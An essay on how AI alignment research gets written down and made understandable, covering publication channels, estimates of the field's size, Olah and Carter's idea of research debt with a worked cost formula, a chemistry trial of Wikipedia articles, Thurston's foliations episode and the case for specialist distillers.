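# Doing alignment research versus making it legible

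## What legible research is, and where alignment research is written down

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it consists of experiments on existing models, such as training a chatbot to admit what it does not know or examining its internal computations for signs of deception. Other work uses mathematics to study agents far more capable than any that exist. Alignment is part of the wider field of technical AI safety, which also includes methods for containing systems whose goals are unverified. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at universities, government bodies and a few dozen small nonprofits. The list keeps changing; in June 2026, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small alignment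 theory group, formed a new nonprofit called Sequent because they thought alignment was "not on track".

Estimates of the number of alignment researchers vary with who is included. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, used the staff pages and publications of about 70 organisations to estimate that technical AI safety had roughly 600 full-time equivalents, twice the estimate for 2022. At McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year, there would be about 750 by the end of 2026. Readers objected that the method misses people outside the organisations known for safety, especially academics, and McAleese agreed. Arb Research (2025), in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on adjusting commercial models' behaviour after their main training. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, could name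 only a handful of groups working directly on the alignment of superintelligent AI, though one reply, using a broader definition of "direct alignment work", put the number at a few hundred people. A fair range is several hundred to perhaps 1,500. More than 300 researchers, a good part of the field, met in one place in December 2025, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

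The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, was one of the first groups to take up the problem. Its researchers worked mainly on what they called agent foundations, the mathematical questions of what it means for a reasoning system to have goals, to trust its own later decisions, or to let people correct it. They also introduced the word "deconfusion" to the field, for research that aims to make a vague question precise enough to think about. Much of their work appeared in technical reports and on web forums rather than in journals, and in 2018 the institute announced that it would keep new results internal unless someone decided to release them. McAleese lists MIRI's technical research as closed in 2024 and counts the institute as an advocacy organisation from that year.

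### A definition, and five levels

Research is legible when its author has recorded it so that a competent person who never spoke to the author can understand it, check it and build on it. "Competent" means having the normal training for the subject, so a topology proof can be legible even if a lawyer can't follow it. The condition that the reader never spoke to the author matters because alignment is a small field, and many readers have already heard an idea in conversation before they read about it. A page of hints is enough for them, but it may be useless to an equally able reader who hasn't heard the idea.

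Readers may be able to understand, check or build on a result without being able to do all three. For example, a blog post may explain a finding well but omit the prompts and data needed to test it, while a folder of code may let a stranger rerun an experiment without knowing why it matters. Legibility is therefore a matter of degree, and most of what alignment researchers produce fits one of five levels.

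| Level | Typical form | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | A hunch, a lesson from a failed training run, a remark after a talk | Nothing, short of finding the person who knows |
| Private note | A shared document, a laboratory memo | Read it and question the author, if invited; nobody else knows that it exists |
| Public note | A forum post | Find it, cite it and object to it, but often fill gaps by guesswork or by writing to the author |
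| Full paper | Methods, data or proofs, and the relation to earlier work | Check the steps, then repeat or extend the work without the author's help |
| Distilled explanation | A reworked account, often by someone other than the discoverer | Grasp the idea quickly and use it, going back to the paper for the details |

The rows form only a rough progression. A private note can become a public one without any change to its text, but turning a forum post into a full paper usually takes weeks of new work, such as running control experiments, proving missing lemmas and searching for earlier results. *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020) defines distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand. Distillation helps readers understand research more than it helps them check it, because a good explainer often leaves out the proofs.

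Much knowledge stays in the top row. One commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post pointed out that the people who make commercial models more honest are learning a lot about how to supervise AI systems, and regretted that they do not publish what they learn.

### What legibility is not

It is easy to slide from "legible" to "published", "right" or "worth reading". Three cases keep these apart.

Infra-Bayesianism is public, but few people can follow it. It is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when the truth lies outside every hypothesis it can represent, and its creators published it as a long and very technical series of forum posts. Adam Shimi, who did not help create the theory, later wrote an "unwrapped" version, which Raemon's page lists among its distillations. The theory may be correct, and it may turn out to be among the most important things the field has produced,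 but that would not make the original posts any easier to check.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes a clear memo on why a training method failed, attaches the data and links the code. Any colleague can understand the failure, rerun the experiment and try a fix. The memo is legible but not public, so a team outside the company may spend three months on the same method before finding that it fails.

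The last case is a clear public argument that is wrong, and the replies to Nguyen and Barnett contain a small one. A commenter argued that new sciences usually grow out of trial and error rather than theory, and offered as evidence that no developed theory of reactors existed when physicists built the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor. Another reader answered that the physicists already understood chain reactions and had thought of control rods well before any pile ran. The commenter struck out the sentence and replaced it with a narrower claim about the experimental piles of 1939 to 1941. The original statement was perfectly legible. It was also false, and its clarity is what let a stranger see where. (Had the commenter written only that history favours experiment, there would have been nothing definite to correct.)

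Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) uses "legible" in a second sense, to describe problems that company leaders and policymakers can readily recognise. In this sense, legibility is a property of the problem rather than the write-up.

### The channels and their checks

Alignment researchers write in at least five kinds of place, and the amount of checking varies enormously between them.

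Shared private documents are the least visible form of alignment writing. An author circulates a draft to a few colleagues, who argue in the margins. The criticism can be excellent, since the readers know the subject and have no audience to impress, but only the people on the list see it, and a later reader of the finished piece cannot tell which objections the author has already met. Arb Research calls this literature "gdoc samizdat", after the banned texts that Soviet readers copied and shared by hand, and leaves it out of its annual survey. The survey's compilers write that they try to include early and illegible work, but "in general we fail". People who judge the field from such surveys therefore miss much of this work.

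Most public notes appear on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the AI Alignment Forum, which shares LessWrong's software and database. On LessWrong, readers check posts after publication by voting and commenting. The Forum, launched in 2018, also reviews some posts before they appear there. According to its 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 full members could post without review and promote other people's posts. Anyone else's submission enters a queue, and the Forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a refusal. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime. Moderators working at that speed can judge whether a post is relevant and competent, but they can't check a long proof.

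The AI Alignment Forum restricts membership because researchers asked it to. When the organisers consulted researchers before the launch, almost none wanted to take part in an open forum, given the usual quality of open forums, according to a reply in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. The reply was to a complaint that outsiders could not see how anyone became a member. The organisers vet both members and submissions heavily, and aim for a higher standard of content than on LessWrong. Suitable content still includes any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab, even a rough idea. Since full members also post without review, a post's presence on the Forum is better evidence that its author is competent than that anyone has examined its argument closely.

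arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, hosts most of the full papers. Its volunteer moderators look at whether a submission is on topic, self-contained and properly presented, and the server is explicit that this is not peer review. Two recent rules have tightened the entrance. The computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, which bears on alignment more than on most subjects, since a review article is one common form of distillation and a position paper is a natural home for an argument about future systems. And in July 2026 CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. Such a rule catches carelessness. A carefully prepared paper with a false conclusion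 passes as before.

AI companies publish on their own blogs and in technical reports. Each company decides how to check its work before publication, and outsiders often cannot repeat the work because the experiments used unreleased models or training data. These reports can be very well explained and still fall short on the second part of the definition.

Only the conferences and journals routinely assign independent reviewers to read a whole paper before publishing it. The large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) send each submission to several reviewers and accept roughly a fifth to a third of them. Reviewers may have only a few hours for each paper and no special knowledge of alignment, so acceptance is better evidence that a paper's method is sound than that its argument about superintelligence is. Many papers pass through more than one of these channels. An idea may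 begin in a private document, appear as a forum post, go up on arXiv and reach a conference a year later. By then, the people closest to it may have moved on to other work.

### Why a field without foundations pays more

How much work a write-up takes depends on how much the author can take for granted. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that researchers in mature sciences share a paradigm, which supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers can't rely on common ground. Kuhn's example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) was the study of light before Newton, when each rival school had its own theory and every author felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Once a textbook exists, a researcher can begin where it ends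 and write short articles for colleagues who have read it.

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, explains that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems.

An author in computational complexity can state in one sentence that a problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly verify. Readers know at once what the claim means, why it matters and what a proof should look like. Before presenting a new result, an author asking whether an advanced AI would accept correction has to say what counts as an agent, a goal and a correction, defend those choices against the ones other researchers made, and explain why a theorem about an idealised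 agent should hold for a trained neural network. Readers have to learn these definitions, and then learn different ones for the next paper.

Newcomers have the same difficulty. Instead of a textbook, the AI Alignment Forum recommended four introductory series of posts that covered several paradigms. One reader who started at the top of the list in late 2021 later reported that the first series was a confusing introduction.

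Making research legible takes more extra work in some areas than in others. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models now share many techniques and test models, so a paper on that subject can skip much of the background. But even in 2026, the people replying to Nguyen and Barnett could not agree on whether this kind of work counts as alignment research, and several wrote more about what the term should cover than about any result.

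Explaining research takes time that a researcher could spend finding something new, and it takes longer in alignment than in other fields. The immediate audience can also be tiny. Arb Research's *Methodology* divides the field into about 70 research agendas. If McAleese's 600 people were spread evenly across them, each agenda would have eight or nine people, few enough to tell one another everything in a weekly call. The real distribution is far from even, but many ideas must have roughly that many close readers today.

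That is a reason to talk instead of writing, but the field's growth is a reason to write things down. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by 20 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles in about four years, so at least half of the people working in it by then will have missed every conversation from before they joined. They inherit only what somebody wrote down, along with the research debt, meaning the explaining and tidying that nobody did. When is an hour of explanation worth giving up an hour of discovery?

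## Research debt and what it costs a field

Whether to spend time explaining an idea better depends mostly on how many people will need it and how much of their time a better explanation would save. Olah and Carter (2017) argued in *Research Debt* that researchers in most fields explain far too little. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote most of the essay, and Shan Carter illustrated it. They published it in Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning.

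Olah and Carter compare learning a subject with climbing a mountain. Researchers who reach the top add a few stones of their own, so the next generation has further to climb. People in the field tend to see the long climb as a sign of how much their predecessors achieved, and even take some pride in it. Olah and Carter think that outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make the climb far easier. They call the needless part of it research debt, after the debts programmers run up when they write software in a hurry.

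### Four kinds of debt

The essay lists four kinds of debt, and Raemon quotes the list in full. The most familiar is poor exposition, in which an important idea has no good explanation, so every reader has to struggle with it alone.

Undigested ideas are a different problem, because better prose will not fix them. Most ideas start out rough and become much easier to understand once somebody finds the right analogies and vocabulary, which takes further thinking about the subject itself. Olah and Carter note that some people have done this thinking about their own ideas but kept the far more developed versions private, often because journals would not accept them as new work. The debt then remains in the public record even though somebody understands the idea well.

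Researchers can also get stuck with bad abstractions and notation, usually the first that anyone tried. For example, physicists still call an object with extra electrons negative. Alignment more often suffers from having no standard notation.

The last kind of research debt is noise. A researcher who wants one plain sentence about each new paper has to work hard to extract it, and there are far too many papers. Olah and Carter think that experts, who already know the field, experience research debt mainly in this form. Alignment has plenty of it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises some 800 links, and its compilers, who spent only about two hours on each entry, concede that the result is "still too long to read". At an hour per link, a reader would need 20 working weeks. Summaries can also add noise. A commenter speaking for AE Studio, one of the listed groups,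 pointed out that the review linked correctly to the group's work but gave titles that did not exist, and that it cited a critique that did not seem to exist either.

### Who borrows, and who repays

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison between flawed code and debt in 1992. *Technical debt* quotes him as saying that a little debt speeds up development if programmers promptly repay it with a rewrite, and that every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest.

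Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a confusing part of a program. The job would take four days if the code were tidy but takes six as things stand, and the extra two days are the interest on the debt. Tidying the code would take five days. For a single feature, tidying first would therefore take nine days instead of six, but for three similar features it would take 17 days instead of 18. Fowler concludes that interest is due only when somebody has to work on the messy code, so a horrible module that nobody touches can stay horrible. Similarly, an unexplained idea doesn't slow a research field down if nobody ever needs it.

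The comparison is weaker when it comes to who bears the consequences. Even in software, according to *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the programmer who takes a shortcut can usually leave the consequences to somebody else, such as a maintenance engineer, a help desk or a customer. But a software company often employs both the programmer and the maintainer, so a manager can at least compare the hours saved with the hours lost and order a clean-up. Suppose an alignment researcher saves ten hours by posting a hasty account of a result, and 40 readers at other institutions each lose an afternoon to it. No manager is responsible for both the researcher's time and the readers' time, and neither side agreed to a loan. In this respect research debt is more like pollution, which is one reason authors explain too little.

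Working out what a cryptic post means doesn't reduce research debt unless the reader writes up what they learned. Otherwise the next reader has to do the same work, whereas a programmer who tidies a module helps every later programmer.

Ideas become harder to explain the longer researchers wait. *Managing Technical Debt* warns that documentation gets harder to write as memories fade, and that sometimes only one person understands a part of a system, although "everyone moves on eventually". Lucy Keer, whose blog post *Research debt, double distilled* condenses Olah and Carter's essay, describes in the comments grasping the intuition behind a piece of mathematics and then finding it too obvious to be worth writing down. The best time to explain an idea may therefore be soon after understanding it, when few people have asked for an explanation.

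Research debt can disappear when researchers abandon an approach, just as technical debt disappears when a company retires the system that carries it. In a field whose methods and models change every few months, this is a serious argument for leaving some work unexplained, but it is also easy to abuse. Fowler warns that teams who neglect quality to move faster usually misjudge the tradeoff, because the mess slows them down within weeks rather than months.

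### The cost formula

Olah and Carter use the term interpretive labour for the effort of getting an idea from one mind into another. The explainer and the audience share this work, so the less the explainer does, the more is left for the audience. When one person explains to many, the total work of understanding grows with the number of readers, while the work of explaining stays the same. Olah's blog posts averaged more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saved about 28 hours in total.

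A footnote in the essay applies this to a group of N researchers who all want to understand one another. Each researcher explains one idea, which takes *a* hours however many people read it, and reads the other N − 1 explanations, which take *b* hours each. Each researcher therefore spends *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours, which Olah and Carter simplify to *a* + *b*N. The more time researchers spend explaining their ideas, the less time others spend understanding them. As the group grows, *b* matters more. Shortening each explanation's reading time by one hour saves each member of a ten-person group nine hours, and each member of a 101-person group 100 hours.

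How long should people spend on explaining, then? That depends on how quickly *b* falls as *a* rises, which Olah and Carter do not specify. The following illustration is not theirs, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each reader needs *c*/*a* hours, so that doubling the time spent on an explanation halves the time needed to understand it, and let *c* be 100. The cost per researcher becomes

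*a* + (N − 1)*c*/*a*.

The first term is time spent explaining and the second is time spent reading. Multiplied together they always give (N − 1)*c*, whatever the value of *a*, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The cost is therefore lowest when *a* = √((N − 1)*c*), at which point researchers spend as long explaining as they do reading. (Setting the derivative, 1 − (N − 1)*c*/*a*², to zero gives the same answer.)

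| Group | Hours explaining | Hours to read one colleague | Hours reading everyone | Total per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 researchers, best choice | 30 | 3.3 | 30 | 60 |
| 101 researchers, best choice | 100 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 101 researchers, old habits | 30 | 3.3 | 333 | 363 |

Members of the larger group have 11 times as many colleagues to follow. If they adjust by spending more time on their explanations, the total time each spends writing and reading rises a little more than threefold. If they put in only as much effort explaining as people did in the group of ten, it rises sixfold, because each saves 70 hours of writing compared with adjusting but spends 233 more hours reading.

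Few people would put in 363 hours, or even 200. Suppose the 101 researchers can spare only 60 hours each and still spend 30 of them on explaining. Each can then follow nine colleagues, and the researchers will tend to split into about ten groups that know little of one another's work. Olah and Carter also predict, in general terms, that at some size understanding everybody else takes too much effort, so people specialise to cope, and that the field fragments if the debt keeps growing. Dividing the 60 hours differently wouldn't help, because a researcher with H hours can follow at most H²/4*c* colleagues, which is nine for 60 hours and 100 for 200 hours.

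### Where the formula goes wrong

Hardly any field works like this. Nobody in alignment tries to read everyone's work, and nobody should. If *r* people will read an explanation, the best amount of time to spend on it is √(*rc*). If alignment researchers were spread evenly across agendas, each author would have about eight close readers, which in the illustration justifies 28 hours of explaining. So a specialist in a field of 600 people is in much the same position as a member of the ten-person group. People who will join the field later also count as readers. If an idea stays useful for the roughly four years it takes the field to double, it may have 16 readers, which raises the best amount of time to 40 hours.

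Most ideas aren't worth reading, because they turn out to be wrong or trivial, or their own author drops them within a month. Suppose one idea in 100 will matter to 100 people and the rest to nobody, and that a thorough explanation takes 100 hours. Explaining all 100 ideas thoroughly would take 10,000 hours. Writing a two-hour note on each would take 200, and the author could then spend another 100 on the idea that people take up. Fowler gives similar advice for messy code, which is to clean it up gradually, a little with each new feature, so that most of the effort goes into the code people work on most often. The weakness of starting with rough notes is that a bad explanation drives readers away, so an author whose note gets no response can't tell whether the idea was useless or the note was unreadable.

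The illustration also assumes that everyone's time is equally valuable. If an hour of a leading researcher's time is worth four of a typical reader's, the best amount of time to spend on an explanation for 100 readers falls from 100 hours to 50. Extra work on an explanation also can't keep saving readers time at the rate the formula assumes. Under that formula, 400 hours of work would let people understand a difficult idea in 15 minutes, which is absurd. Past some point, more polishing doesn't help because readers have to think the idea through themselves.

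These corrections mostly favour explaining less, but the formula also leaves out a benefit to the author. Olah and Carter remark that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. To the extent that writing an explanation exposes gaps in the author's own thinking, some of those hours are research hours, and explaining takes less time away from discovery than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out how easily a reader can spot an error, which may differ greatly between two explanations that take equally long to read.

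For alignment, the formula supports writing something short about most ideas that survive a first check, and putting weeks of work only into those that many people need or will need.

### Has debt split the field?

Evidence could test Olah and Carter's prediction about fragmentation. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured one well-known split, between AI safety researchers, who include most alignment researchers, and AI ethics researchers, who study bias, accountability and other present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

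In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same kind, significantly more than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The connections between the two communities depend on a few people. Only 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of these connections, and removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of same-kind collaborations to 89.7 per cent.

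The split between safety and ethics researchers is real, but it is poor evidence for research debt. Roytburg and Miller trace it to disagreements about values and methods. Ethics researchers worry that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, while engineers on the safety side find it hard to turn calls for justice into changes to a model. Clearer writing would not settle these disagreements. Co-authorship is also a crude measure of understanding, because a safety researcher may read ethics papers every week without ever co-writing one with an ethics researcher.

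People in any growing field specialise, however good its explanations are, so specialisation alone is weak evidence of research debt. A better sign would be two groups working on the same problem in different vocabularies without learning from each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest some candidates. Ethics researchers study "transparency" and safety researchers study "interpretability", and both are trying to deal with models whose workings nobody can see. Researchers working on "accountability" and on "scalable oversight" are both concerned with how people can reliably supervise complex systems. A good explanation that covered both literatures might save effort in cases like these, though Roytburg and Miller did not test this.

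### A trial of explanation in chemistry

The strongest evidence on whether explanation changes what researchers do comes from a randomised trial in chemistry by Thompson and Hanley (2017), *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They searched textbooks and course lists from leading universities for topics that Wikipedia did not cover, and paid doctoral students $100 an article to fill the gaps. The students wrote 43 articles averaging about 240 words, mostly on graduate-level subjects such as the synthesis of hydrastine. In January 2015 Thompson and Hanley uploaded a randomly chosen half and held the others back as a control group.

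They then checked whether chemists' papers had come to resemble the uploaded articles. They compared the words in each article with the words in papers from 50 leading chemistry journals, giving extra weight to rare words. The papers came from a six-month period before the upload and another that began three months after it. Scientific language drifts, and the journals' similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.08 percentage points. Their similarity to the uploaded articles rose slightly. The difference between the two groups was 0.12 points, or about one in every 830 meaningful words.

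That is a small number, but it is an average over nearly 900,000 paper-article pairs, most of which had little in common. Among the more similar pairs, the effect was about 50% larger. Because Thompson and Hanley chose at random which articles to upload, they can also rule out the explanation that popular topics attract both encyclopedia articles and new papers.

The effect appeared in the introductions, results and conclusions of the chemists' papers. Thompson and Hanley found no significant effect in the methods sections, where a change in the experiments themselves would show. They caution that most chemists plan their experiments more than nine months before publication, so the trial may have ended too early to detect one. Papers cited in the uploaded articles later received about 21 per cent more citations than papers cited in the withheld articles, but a gap of that size could easily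 have arisen by chance. The papers that resembled the uploaded articles were cited neither more nor less than others.

Cheap, short explanations therefore changed how chemists described their work, and perhaps which earlier papers they knew about. The trial did not measure whether the chemists discovered anything sooner. Thompson and Hanley calculate that Wikipedia spreads knowledge about 2,000 times more cheaply than conferences and other traditional means, but they measure benefit by the number of words changed in later papers. The figure is good evidence that explanation can reach a large audience at little cost, but it gives almost no indication of how much the audience gains.

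Alignment writing also has far fewer readers than the new chemistry articles, which averaged more than 4,400 views a month each. Thompson and Hanley ran a second wave with 45 econometrics articles, which drew only about 100 views a month, too few for them to distinguish the average effect from zero. An explanation of a single alignment agenda probably has about as few readers as the econometrics articles did. It might still be worth writing if it saves a few dozen people several days each, but a study that counts words across a whole literature would not detect the benefit.

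### How Thurston emptied a field

William Thurston, a leading geometer of the twentieth century, believed that his way of writing had helped drive people out of a subject. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1993), he describes his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. The subject was popular when he took it up as a graduate student. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems, including one that settled which spaces have a foliation. He published the most important of them, but he was proving results faster than he could write them up.

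Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the study of foliations. They advised one another and their students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston thought the subject still had interesting questions, and he believed that neighbouring areas would have progressed much faster if more people had stayed.

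Thurston offers two explanations. One is research debt, though he does not use the term. His papers followed the usual formidable style and relied on background that readers in a young subject did not share. They included remarks such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", which meant a great deal to him but mystified most other people. Students found the key proofs too hard to learn.

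Thurston's other explanation concerns credit. He had assumed that mathematicians wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves and to have theorems left to prove. Explaining his work better might have made this problem worse by helping him answer the remaining questions even sooner.

Thurston worked differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He had conjectured that every such space breaks up into pieces with a regular geometry, and had proved this for a large class known as Haken manifolds. He spent most of his effort on teaching the concepts behind the proof rather than on the full proof itself. He wrote up notes from a graduate course and posted new instalments every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars around the world worked through the notes, though even these readers complained that a single section could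 take three weeks. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour's lecture to explain them to analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. The cost formula uses a single figure for reading time, so it doesn't account for how much that time depends on what the reader already knows.

This time the subject flourished. Many mathematicians learned Thurston's ways of thinking, and some found their own proofs of his theorem. He was deliberately slow to publish proofs of everything he knew, which left room for others to earn credit. When he wrote papers with the substance of his own proof, he got almost no feedback. He also doubted that anyone would prove the general conjecture by extending his argument, and Grigori Perelman did prove it by a different method in 2002 and 2003. Thurston did more for the field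 by explaining concepts than he would have by spending the same time perfecting the proof. But he regretted not having published more, and felt that he had lost touch with the subject as it developed.

This is one man's account of his own career, and he started explaining more and claiming less at the same time, so we can't tell which change kept people in the subject. *As Thurston Says* criticises the common habit of drawing general conclusions from famous mathematicians' remarks, and uses Thurston's essay as its main case; mathematicians' views on how mathematics works differ widely and change over time. The evacuation was also incomplete, since Thurston says that a few people stayed and made interesting progress.

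Thurston's point about entry barriers probably applies to alignment better than his point about credit. Alignment still has plenty of unsolved problems for newcomers, but its most mathematical parts look a good deal like foliations did, with a few people producing difficult work for readers who lack the background. Unlike Thurston's readers, they often have no settled expert opinion to rely on when they can't follow an argument, because alignment researchers don't agree on what counts as a proof that an AI system is safe. Mathematicians, by contrast, quickly accepted Thurston's theorem on Haken manifolds and began to use it, partly because they trusted him and partly because experts vouched for the proof after he talked them through it.

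## Distillation and who should do it

The alignment field has had trouble finding and keeping people who are good at distillation, the work of making existing ideas easier to understand and use. Olah and Carter warn in *Research Debt* against treating distillation as polish, because a good explanation often changes the idea itself.

### One idea, before and after

In *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) proposed a new way to work out from data which of several variables came first. The central definition is roughly this. A partition of a set S divides it into parts that don't overlap. A factorisation of S is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element of S. The history of a partition X is the smallest group of factors that settles which part of X an element falls in, and X comes before Y if X's history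 lies inside Y's. A mathematician can check all of this, but many readers won't see what it has to do with time.

About a year and a half later, *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) explained the same mathematics with drawings and short exercises. The drawings encourage readers to think of the set as a rectangle, or a box with more dimensions, with each factor as a direction. The following example works the same way, though it is not Wache's. A sender transmits a 0 or a 1 down a noisy line, which sometimes flips it.

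| | Line leaves the bit alone | Line flips the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Sender sends 0 | Receiver gets 0 | Receiver gets 1 |
| Sender sends 1 | Receiver gets 1 | Receiver gets 0 |

The factors are the row and the column. You need only the row to know what the sender sent, but you need both to know what the receiver got. The history of the sent bit therefore lies inside the history of the received bit, so the sent bit came first.

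The picture also shows how data can reveal the order. Suppose the sender sends a 1 seven times in ten, and the line flips one bit in ten whatever its value. Somebody finds a long record of the paired bits, with no label to show which bit in each pair was sent. If they sort the pairs by the sent bit, the two bits disagree in 10 per cent of pairs whether that bit is 0 or 1. If they sort by the received bit, the two disagree in 4.5 per cent of pairs when it is 1 and 21 per cent when it is 0. Only the sent bit is independent of the flipping, so only it can be the row. Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the usual tool for such questions, can't give the direction of an arrow between two variables like these.

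A LessWrong moderator who promoted Wache's post praised the exercises and said the pictures had made factorisations look like boxes. The moderator also found the pictures less helpful towards the end, and came away with weaker intuitions about causal inference. This is only one person's verdict, but it is the right sort of evidence because it concerns what a reader could do after reading the post.

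### Summaries, reviews, lessons and popular writing

Other kinds of writing also make research easier to approach. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, is a useful example for comparing them. Only a little of the information about most systems matters far away from them. A thermometer, for example, responds to the temperature of a gas and not to the position of each molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that very different minds will therefore learn roughly the same high-level concepts.

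AISafety.info's *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* summarizes the hypothesis in two bullet points and then lists critiques. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a literature review, lists some of the people involved, gives an estimate that between one and ten full-time equivalents work on the subject, and links to their output. Someone who reads both will know what the idea is and whom to ask about it, but won't be able to use it in a proof.

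*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) separates the general hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account of abstractions as redundant information, so a reader can accept the hypothesis while doubting the mathematics. It also formally proves several of Wentworth's results and criticises the agenda's progress and methods.

Distillation has the same aim as teaching, but a teacher can see where a student gets stuck and try another example, while a distiller has to guess where readers will have trouble. Popular writing can succeed by giving readers an accurate impression of a subject, but a distillation fails if researchers enjoy it and still can't use the idea.

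### Can researchers hand the job over?

In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth (2022) proposed that some people should specialise in explaining other people's alignment research. Many technical researchers, Wentworth wrote, are "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas, and even the better ones take a long time. For example, Wentworth had recently shown that two definitions of an abstraction are equivalent. One defines it as information that is repeated in many parts of a system, and the other as information that matters at a distance. The post explaining this came out about two months after the rough mathematics was done, because a decent explanation took so much work. Wentworth still didn't think the explanation was very good, and had not yet written a good account of why the result was interesting.

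Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller picks published work and explains it, adding new examples, the intuitive story behind the argument and why the work matters. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up the researchers' current thinking. Adjuncts can also speed up the research by finding examples the researchers can use.

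The skills on Wentworth's list are demanding. A distiller must invent examples while reading or discussing mathematics, extract the central story from an argument, and write or draw well enough to convey it. Distillers also have to do most of the work of understanding the researcher and making the ideas clear to the reader, so that neither has to struggle. An adjunct needs to write decent things quickly and often, without much perfectionism, and an independent distiller must do all this with little help.

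Olah and Carter seem to rule out any such arrangement. They argue that refining an idea can take as much effort and deep understanding as discovering it, so researchers can't outsource the work to less skilled non-experts. They also say that one person can't write a textbook that clears the whole research debt, because nobody has the energy to polish every idea from scratch. But *Research Debt* also calls for specialists. Olah and Carter rank the research distiller alongside the theoretician, the experimentalist and the research engineer, and complain that almost nobody fills the role. They and Wentworth agree that distillers need rare skills. Their view conflicts with that of a commenter on Wentworth's post, who thought that many people not good enough to do very effective alignment research might do better as distillers.

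Distillation probably takes more skill when the original work is less finished. Garrabrant had published full definitions and proofs, so Wache, whose post came out of MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could concentrate on making them intelligible. That took real mathematical ability, but not the ability to invent the theory. Jenner, Lang and Chan had to supply missing proofs before they could explain natural abstractions, and they found claims that the theory didn't support. Wentworth replied that one of these claims had been too strong, and that intuitions from physics had made it look safer than it was. A weaker mathematician might have missed the mistake and repeated it in a readable explanation.

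A distiller can be worth having even if they work more slowly than the researcher. Suppose a researcher would need two months, or about 340 hours, to explain a result, and a distiller would need four months plus 40 hours of the researcher's time for questions and corrections. This saves the researcher 300 hours, which is worthwhile if the distiller would have discovered less in four months than the researcher does in 300 hours. It stops being worthwhile when the drafts need so many corrections that the researcher might as well have written them. The case for using a distiller also weakens as the distiller gets better, because someone who can reconstruct difficult proofs and invent good examples can often do original research too. Mark Xu, Wentworth's example of an adjunct, had written up some of the thinking of Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, apparently with the aim of doing technical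 research later. Wentworth called that a good strategy and expected it to be common.

Several commenters doubted that distillation is separate from research. One pointed out that researchers, like distillers, read something, feel confused and gradually become less confused, and that somebody preparing an explanation may discover that the original is wrong. This commenter had spent much of the previous five months writing explanations, and suspected that writing them had taught the writer more than reading them would teach anyone else. If so, a researcher who leaves the explaining to someone else would learn less. Another commenter thought distillation suited mathematics, where the unit of work is a theorem that somebody may have written up badly. To this commenter, conceptual alignment research looked more like a long argument, with replies and retractions spread across posts, talks and papers,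 and it was less clear what a distiller would do other than join in.

A mathematician who works in both arithmetic and enumerative geometry objected to relieving authors of the duty to explain their work. The commenter wrote that authors in arithmetic geometry do much of the explaining, while poor and incomplete explanations are standard in enumerative geometry. Enumerative geometers sometimes move faster as a result, but they leave gaps in the foundations that later cause a "lot of pain". This is one person's impression, and the commenter admitted that the comparison was more about rigour than explanation.

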